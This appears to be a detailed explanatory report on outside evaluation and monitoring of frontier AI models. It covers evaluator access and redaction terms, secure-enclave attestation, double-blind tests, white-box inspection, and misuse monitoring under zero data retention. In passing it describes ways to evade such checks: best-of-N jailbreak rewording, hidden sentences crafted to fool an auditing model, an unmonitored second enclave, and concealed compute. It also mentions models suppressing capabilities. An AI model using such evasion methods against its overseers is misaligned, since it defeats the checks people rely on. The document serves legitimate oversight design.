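The other refusal was about data. On August 3 METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets, and offered to carry on without them if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to carry on without them, saying they would take substantial extra time to assemble. Four days later METR submitted a draft warning that it might have missed important events. OpenAI then collected a fuller set of transcripts, and on August 14 it agreed to most of a revised request. The prospect of a published warning probably helped. An evaluator should therefore insist on the right to list in the report every request the developer refused and the developer's reasons.

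A developer can also restrict an evaluator through its security rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, activity logs, limits on taking copies out of the building, and a ban on joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Lawyers in American patent cases already read source code under similar rules, on the owner's secured computers. These rules let a developer show more than it otherwise would, and secure hardware may eventually provide some of the same protection. But they also give the developer control of the evaluator's notes. At OpenAI, the team wrote part of its first draft on the premises and worked on it elsewhere only after OpenAI had sent the document to the team's outside accounts. A neutral third party could hold a copy of the notes so that the evaluator doesn't lose them in a dispute.

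### Redaction and publication

OpenAI agreed from the start that the evaluators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these quotes in the public version, and the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The evaluators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

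Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower redaction terms for future evaluators at that company. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Critics think this would still let the company remove too much. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be a political and commercial question. Their objection to Amodei's proposal applies more strongly to the OpenAI review, where the company also set the dates, could cut any non-public fact, and kept the main model closed.

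OpenAI behaved better than its contract required. It twice invited the evaluators back, and each time they gathered evidence that made their report more thorough. It also gave a reason for closing the model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This conduct is a reason to trust the report, but another evaluator who signed the same terms could not count on the same treatment.

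Some power to redact is hard to avoid, since a full account of a weak safeguard would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues would limit this power to a short list of grounds, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The parties could also name someone they both trust to rule on disputed redactions.

The two sides must also agree whether to publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. A bare statement may do harm if people take it to mean that the developer passed. Some agreements might let the developer withdraw before publication. More developers would then volunteer, but the worst findings would be the most likely to go unpublished. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, followed by the developer's own statement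 of which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the rest.

METR has had less restrictive terms for other work. For its Frontier Risk Report, which includes the results of the pilot at Anthropic, it sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their models, internal use of AI and monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, all four companies let METR publish the report without their approval, although the published version leaves out some supporting detail without marking every omission.

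Readers also need to know how far they can rely on a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much the auditor had to take on the company's word. The similarly named AL1 to AL3 describe what a developer hands over. AAL-1 is the best current practice. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper also recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they change. A finding about the bank's model, for example, might lapse when the developer replaces the model.

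### Where serious findings go

During the pilot, Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within 24 hours of METR finding it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix something. Goodwill was enough in this case, but the fix probably cost Anthropic little. Goodwill might not be enough if a finding called for delaying a profitable model.

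Under one proposal, the evaluator reports first to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety and accountable for the company's response. If the problem is serious or remains unsolved, it goes to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As these assessments mature, a government body would become the last resort. Developers may be reluctant to volunteer for an inspection that can end with a report to the government, so the contract needs to specify how serious a finding must be to go to the government, which body would receive it, and what the evaluator would still withhold.

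The contract should also protect the evaluator from legal action for work done in good faith and within the agreed scope. Without that protection, an evaluator might test less or soften the conclusions. A private report may not stay private. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's forensic report. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such an order, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. It should also preserve the evaluator's right to blow the whistle.

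### Payment and independence

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the review but accepted free credits, as its standing policy allows. METR used the credits to read OpenAI's own data, so it gained little financially, but the credits gave OpenAI some control over how much the evaluators could read. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the evaluators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

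An unpaid evaluator is not fully independent if it needs the company's permission for its next inspection. METR says that its work relies on good relations with AI companies. While writing the report, its staff were aware that a harsh one might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. To its credit, METR says that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though its staff stand by their substantive claims. Legally required audits would reduce this pressure.

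Many auditors cannot work unpaid. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for new ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient firm. It also proposes a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Charnock and colleagues add that no payment should depend on the findings.

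Chiodo worries that auditors who stay at a company for a long time, with a badge, a desk and staff drinks on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and few people are qualified. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues who have never worked at the company review the evaluators' findings.

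### The promises of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay that committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with a public letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum asked for the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as an internal assessor has. It also asked that evaluators be able to reach the company's board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation,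 and that each company admit evaluators with different specialities and points of view. The forum's members were partly setting the terms of their own future work. Still, most of these conditions address problems that had already come up at OpenAI, and admitting several evaluators would make each company less dependent on the judgment of one.

In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an AI accord with the Trump administration. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that they had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, 2027.

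Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the dated commitments don't specify what an auditor may see or publish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that lets the auditor see and publish very little, so the terms of the contracts will matter more than the date.

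### Who may speak to the evaluator

An evaluator can ask staff to explain what the records leave out, and can check the company's official account against theirs. But employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is in the room, or move a sensitive discussion somewhere else. They may also tell an evaluator about worries they have never raised with a manager, which is useful to the evaluator but possibly dangerous for the employees.

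Suppose a safety researcher answers an evaluator's questions about a failed safeguard, and the company then fires her for breaking its rules on sensitive information. She replies that speaking to the evaluator was part of her job.

A company must be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets, even to an evaluator it invited. But a researcher who was never told which conversations were allowed could not have known she was breaking a rule. Even if the company is right to dismiss her, colleagues who hear about it may say less to the next evaluator.

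An access agreement can reduce this uncertainty. It can name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, list the subjects that need approval first, and let the evaluator talk to people without a manager present. It should also protect employees who answer in good faith. As The News International describes it, the protection from retaliation in the forum's letter covers the evaluator, who can return to another employer when the inspection ends. Employees have more to lose, so they need a written promise from the company that they will not be dismissed for honest answers within the agreed limits.

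## Inspecting a model inside a secure enclave

Even under a good access agreement, each side has to trust the other with its secrets. A developer that gives an evaluator its weights has to trust the evaluator not to copy or lose them. An evaluator who sends test questions through the developer's API has to trust the developer not to keep them, because a model that has trained on the questions will score better than it should. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

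Both sides of an inspection can send their secrets to an enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result. Attestation lets both sides do this without trusting whoever owns the machine.

### How attestation works

For attestation, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

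When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. After the key is created, the software is measured in layers, starting with the firmware that boots the machine, then the operating system, then the application that will run the test. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, so the chain of fingerprints covers them all.

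The chip puts these fingerprints in a report and signs it. The report also contains a random number that the person checking has just chosen. Without that number, a dishonest host could replay an old report from when the enclave ran trustworthy software. The report also includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The user sets up an encrypted channel with that key, so the host cannot show a report from one machine and divert the data to another.

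A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. Developers can solve this with a reproducible build, which means publishing source code that anyone can compile into an identical file. Users can then read the code, compile it and work out what fingerprint the enclave should report, or ask someone they trust to do so. If the enclave is running a different program, one honest person can expose it by finding the mismatch and publishing it.

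Users send data only if the signature is genuine, the random number is correct, and every measurement matches. They still have to trust the chip maker's unpublished firmware, but they can see its version in the report and refuse a chip whose firmware has known flaws.

### A test that neither side can read

Trask, Messing and colleagues use a classic puzzle to explain how an enclave can protect two users from each other as well as from the host. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both numbers and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation before sending in a balance.

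A double-blind evaluation extends the idea to a model and a test. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. With PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, it goes as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts an enclave on it.
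3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each gives the other a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format, to write code against.
5. Each uploads its real secret and its code, with any trade secrets in the code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

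An evaluator can approve code that is partly blacked out because a separate program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave. This shows the evaluator that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, without revealing how the model works.

Inspecting a model inside a secure enclave applies structured transparency, a 2020 framework for letting organisations work with data they do not share. The parties decide in advance who may learn what from a computation, and use privacy technology to enforce the decision. In an early trial of PySyft, for example, a researcher had to submit each piece of code with policies on its inputs, its outputs and how it would run.

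### What each side can still refuse

This arrangement makes consent a technical requirement, because the code does not run until both sides have approved it. Even if a court ordered a developer to approve a test, the test would not run until the developer did so. A developer's approval of one test also cannot be used to run another.

A secure enclave makes it harder for an evaluator to follow up an unexpected finding. METR's team at OpenAI read its first transcripts, realised they were not enough, and asked for more. Inside an enclave, each new line of enquiry may need new code and another approval, which the developer can withhold. The two sides could reduce this problem by approving a set of related follow-up tests at the start and setting a deadline for decisions on any other requests.

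The party that rents the machine can also switch it off. If that party is the developer, it could end a test when it sees signs that the test is going badly. The parties can guard against this by releasing no results until the test ends, or by having the evaluator rent the machine. It would also help if the evaluator could publicly report that a test had stopped early.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined first tried the method between two organisations, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

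With everyone on a call together, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the other 96% of the time writing the code and agreeing to run it. They had nothing at stake, so a real test might take longer. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

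In 2026, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model sold commercially, into a secure enclave for evaluation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the project in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and *Double Blind Evals* is the accompanying technical paper. The first evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers.

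Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

The technical paper gives no scores, number of questions or running times. Its estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. The pilot is therefore evidence that organisations with real secrets will agree to such a test and can complete it, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe Gemini is.

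Trask, Messing and colleagues also report gaps in the protection. The plan was to run Gemini using only open-source building blocks, so that the check on blacked-out code would cover everything. That required too much engineering work, so some of Google's code went in without full inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but cannot rebuild an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

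Google was therefore the developer, the cloud host and the verifier, and it supplied code that the evaluators could not fully check. The set-up still seems much better than a promise not to keep logs for preventing questions from slipping into training data by accident. It offers much less protection against deliberate cheating. The gaps look fixable, since another company could verify the report and Google could rewrite the remaining code, but someone would have to pay for that work.

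Trask, Messing and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the human effort that legal agreements and code review require. The hardware also needs further development, because leading models are too large for one chip and need a cluster of protected machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place, and two evaluations of one small model have not closed it.

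### Tying the result to the model that customers use

A successful test in an enclave is evidence about the model tested there, but the bank's customers also need to know that the same model is answering them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025) to link the test result to the model that customers use.

The developer and the auditor load an encrypted model and an encrypted test into an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. The statement goes into a public log. The developer later serves the model to customers from another enclave, which checks the log and stops if the model's hash does not match the one recorded there. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the question, the model and the audit score. A customer who receives a harmful answer could use this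 statement to show a regulator where the audit fell short.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

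| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | $0.12 | 202 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Four processor cores in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 for ordinary processors and $0.12 for a GPU. That makes it about 2.2 times as expensive as ordinary processors and 48 times as expensive as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between ordinary processors and a GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. The enclave slowed the processors by only a tenth, and it doubled the price mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

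Limited memory also required compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full model on a GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The protocol allows for compression by having an enclave perform it and certify which full model the compressed one came from, but the certificate does not show that the two behave alike. If compression removes some of a model's knowledge, the compressed version might pass a test for dangerous knowledge that the full version would fail.

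### Inspecting the model's internals

All the tests so far were black-box. White-box tests are harder to arrange because enclaves disable the debugging features engineers normally use to watch a program run, according to the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Any tool for reading activations therefore has to be part of the software that both sides approve.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, discuss "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run tests on a model's internals without receiving its weights. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank with which both have worked, has designed a system for this. It would let an evaluator do four things:

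- copy the model's activations as it works;
- change its internal values and see how its behaviour changes;
- record which of its specialised parts handle each piece of text;
- measure which parts of a prompt most affect the answer.

A further layer controls what leaves the enclave, because an evaluator who could export unlimited activations might learn a good deal about the model's design. An evaluator looking for signs of lying, for example, may need to export only a score for each answer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture of this type that is meant to find what black-box tests can miss, such as capabilities that a model suppresses and dangerous knowledge that its developer failed to remove. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the layer of inspection tools still needs to be built and tested.

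Pour Demain has tried part of the design on hardware from Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results for Tinfoil in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The test used vllm-lens, an open-source inspection tool from the UK AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1. The model has about 744 billion parameters and was spread across eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33 to 38% overhead, and that this kind of protection adds 5 to 7% in normal use.

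The difference comes from how the tool works. A GPU takes its instructions from the computer's main processor and needs hundreds of them to produce one token. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. The inspection tool consists of small programs that copy out activations as each layer of the model runs, and a replay skips these programs. The tool therefore has to turn replay off, so the processor sends every instruction separately. In an enclave, each message takes longer because the link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted.

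Readers can separate these overheads using the published timings. The times in seconds seem to come from an unnamed model other than GLM-5.1. For GLM-5.1, McCann-Sayles and Verma give only percentages, 6.7% in normal operation and 33.4% with the inspection tool.

| How the model ran | Encryption off | Encryption on | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
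| Without replay, no inspection tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Without replay, with the inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

With encryption off, the model takes about 3.6 times as long to run when replay is turned off (1.589 seconds, up from 0.445). Adding the inspection tool then makes no noticeable difference, and the measured time falls slightly. Encryption adds 0.049 seconds to a normal run but 0.601 seconds to an inspected one, because the inspected run has many more messages to encrypt.

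A normal run without encryption takes 0.445 seconds, while an inspected run with encryption takes 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Inspection with this tool would add about two thirds of the extra 1.723 seconds (1.122) even without an enclave. Encrypting the inspection adds the other third (0.601).

The figure of 33 to 38% therefore applies to a developer that would otherwise run the same white-box test on an unprotected machine. It badly understates the slowdown for anyone who wants to inspect live traffic this way, since customers would wait several times as long for each answer. A fivefold slowdown is probably tolerable for a test with a few thousand prompts, and it may shrink. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers under inspection, though nobody had done this when they wrote. Google already runs probes in Gemini, which suggests that reading activations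 need not slow a service down much.

### What attestation does not prove

A valid attestation shows an inspector only that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software, but people can easily assume it proves more.

Attestation does not show that the attested model is the one serving customers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an operator could start a second enclave on the same machine, with a different model or no monitoring, and neither enclave could detect the other. The protocol from *Attestable Audits* helps a customer who checks the statement that comes with each answer. A bank's software could check automatically, but a person typing into a chat window is unlikely to check.

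Proving that an operator runs nothing else is much harder. Gloria Z estimates that in a data centre with 10,000 chips, a hidden 1% could perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in one proposed AI treaty. Inspectors might catch this by comparing the declared work with the site's power use and network traffic. They could also send surprise calculations that a chip can finish in time only if it already has the declared weights in memory. These methods would need much more testing before anyone relied on them.

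Attestation also does not show that the software is safe. An enclave will run a program that leaks every secret it receives. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an audit of enclaves that Meta built to process users' messages. The firm found several flaws that broke the promised privacy, and Meta has fixed them. It concluded that attackers can exploit any input the chip does not measure and any check the designers forget. Gloria Z gives examples of inputs that are easy to leave out, such as settings and start-up options that change what a program does without changing its code. The measurements also describe the software only at launch, and an attacker who later takes over the operating system may be able to alter it.

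Third, users have to trust that the hardware maker is honest. Anyone who holds the keys that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA uses to certify its chips could sign a convincing report for an enclave that does not exist. Rival governments may be less willing to trust such a firm than two companies in the same country. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. This makes the result more trustworthy but puts the weights and the test at greater risk, because both are then held in several enclaves and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

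Attackers with physical access to a machine have also defeated enclaves. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that hardware makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and that researchers have regularly bypassed enclave protections in the ten years since the technology appeared. As of October 2025, the agency had found no cloud service that let customers check every layer of a protected virtual machine, the type of enclave that most AI work uses.

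ANSSI still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence because they make many attacks harder, but it advises against relying on them when the host might be hostile. A user with such a host should find one it trusts or use its own hardware in a building it controls. Anyone who still needs protection from the host should attest every layer, release secrets only after attestation succeeds, and install security updates promptly.

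The location of the machine is an important term of an inspection agreement, because whoever controls the building has the best chance of breaking the enclave. It makes sense to put the machine with the party whose secret would do more damage if it leaked. That will usually be the developer, since an evaluator can write new questions but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. The evaluator then carries the remaining risk, and may want a contract that forbids tampering and lets it inspect the site. If neither side will accept the other's building, they could use one controlled by a third party that both trust more than they trust each other.

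### A trusted model that reads the records

An inspector may have a question that testing the model cannot answer, such as whether a developer trained on personal data it had promised not to use. The answer is in the developer's records, but the developer may not want an outsider to read them. A recent proposal called an "auditor in a box" would instead have a language model read the records inside the enclave and release only the answers that both sides had agreed to release.

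The two sides first write and sign a plan that lists the input data, the instructions for the model, any ordinary code that runs alongside it, and the permitted outputs. The enclave rejects anything outside the plan. In one example, a user uploads her own chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The enclave checks that the question fits the plan, sorts the messages, and releases totals with no names or quotations.

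The strictest plans limit each answer to yes or no, which is one bit of information. A few lines of code can enforce this limit even if the model misbehaves. But an inspector who could ask 1,000 questions about one document might extract 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text. The plan should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

The model in the enclave will sometimes be wrong. A developer that it wrongly accuses can appeal by correcting an error in the data or by proposing a second question that would settle the matter, such as whether a name that looked like a real person's belongs to an internal product. Both kinds of appeal take place inside the enclave, so the inspector still does not see the records. A guilty developer could use appeals to search for a wording that gets past the model, so the proposal includes a public log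 of every attempt. A long series of rejected appeals would distinguish such a developer from an honest one, which would have only an occasional correction in the log.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. The model that reads the records has to be open-weight so that both sides can examine it, which means the developer can practise on its own copy. The developer could keep trying until it found a sentence that, when hidden in the records, made the model report that all was well. One defence is to choose at random from several models when the enclave runs, so that the sentence would have to work on all of them. Another is for each side to add a secret filter that looks for such sentences. Nobody has tested these defences against a determined opponent. A public prototype runs the whole process in a real enclave, but it is only a demonstration and lets anyone sign in as both parties.

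The developer could also leave out the incriminating file. An enclave can only analyze the records it receives, and the proposal relies on people to check that those records are complete. An evaluator with employee-like access would find out where the developer keeps the relevant data and connect that data to the enclave, which might then report one bit a week. The evaluator would return from time to time to check that the connection was still in place and to look for new questions to ask. The enclave could keep checking between visits, but the visits would still be needed.

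A developer could use the same method to monitor its customers for misuse. It would encrypt their conversations with a key that only the enclave holds, and could then ask only the questions that the customer had agreed to. It could spot a dangerous request spread over many innocent-looking messages, which is impossible if it deletes each message immediately. However, the conversations would still exist, so a customer that had asked the developer to keep nothing would have to decide whether an encrypted copy was acceptable.

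## Monitoring business customers who want nothing retained

Many large companies faced a similar decision in June 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering them its most capable models unless someone kept their conversations for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and by the end of November Anthropic had redesigned its monitoring so that customers could keep the conversations themselves. The dispute is the fullest real-world test so far of a deployer's power to refuse inspection.

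### What zero data retention promises

Zero data retention is a contract term for businesses that connect their software to a model through its API. The developer stores no prompts or responses after the model has answered, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI offers the same term, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff cannot review the content. A law firm that buys on these terms can tell its clients that no AI company keeps a copy of their information.

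Zero data retention limits storage but has never prevented automated reading. Safety classifiers screen each request, and Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its usage policy. If its systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, even when the customer has zero data retention. Some features also need storage. For example, when a customer submits a batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic holds the data for 29 days.

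### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that deletes each request after checking it can miss an attack spread across several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

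Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a more elaborate operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

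A developer can catch some of these without keeping the text. It could spot the 300 attempts by counting how often each account sets off a filter. Houze's attacker might not set off any filter, so a monitor would need the earlier conversation or a summary of it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. The developers and their customers disagreed about how much it should retain and who should keep the record. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how many attacks a longer memory catches, so customers had to take much of the case for it on trust.

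### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic designated both as "Covered Models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* reserves this category for systems that are much more capable than earlier ones and riskier if misused. By November, the list of Covered Models also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

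Anyone who used a Covered Model had to accept that their conversations would be kept for 30 days. Anthropic stored the conversations of customers who bought directly, and the cloud company stored those of customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. By default, no one at Anthropic could read the conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required otherwise.

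A business that refused retention could keep using older models on its existing terms. A business could also consent for only part of its work by switching retention on in one workspace and leaving it off in the others. On Bedrock, AWS offered no on-screen control at launch, so customers had to send a command to opt in to data sharing.

Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control order. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had opted in for a whole account to restore the zero-retention default, since their permission would otherwise remain in effect after the model they had given it for was withdrawn. The models became available again on July 1.

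Anthropic had taken nothing away from customers who refused the offer, so their choice was arguably still voluntary. But the rule would also cover future models of similar ability, and refusing would mean giving up more with each release.

Businesses in regulated industries objected most to the retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That overstates the law, which governs personal data and allows companies to store it for a lawful purpose. The Next Web more accurately describes such retention as "awkward to sign off".

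Data retention posed practical problems for these customers. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite their contracts. Rules may also restrict who can see its privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. The company's own reviewers have clearance for that material, but a reviewer at Anthropic, however careful, does not.

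In a risk report that The Next Web quoted in August, Anthropic had predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also expected the policy to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

### The developers change their terms

OpenAI instead kept offering zero data retention, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across conversations without ending that option. OpenAI did not name Anthropic in the announcement, but it pointed out that some providers now required customers to let them keep sensitive content. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

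Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers would store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems could still examine them. Competition may have hurried the announcement, but it can hardly explain the whole design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's work on the system with more than 100 businesses. The company had also consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

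Losing these customers would have been expensive for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A single clinic that objected in June would probably have kept using an older model, and Anthropic might never have noticed.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention. The offer covered only a customer's "own internal business applications", which apparently included a tool for the bank's programmers but not its public chat assistant. Some companies that build products on Claude could extend the option to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic.

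Anthropic had introduced the June rule to remove a blind spot, but it accepted that blind spot for these customers for several months. It hasn't said why. It may have thought the risk from well-known companies was tolerable, or the commercial pressure may have been too great.

### How the two designs work

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in full use, a conversation goes through the following steps:

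1. The customer's software sends a prompt, the model answers, and real-time classifiers screen the exchange.
2. The service writes the exchange to the customer's cloud storage, encrypted under the customer's key, and the provider keeps no copy.
3. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
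4. If the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it from storage or through a programming interface.
5. The team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

Private Safety Processing also analyzes related conversations together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to take action. OpenAI's staff see the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

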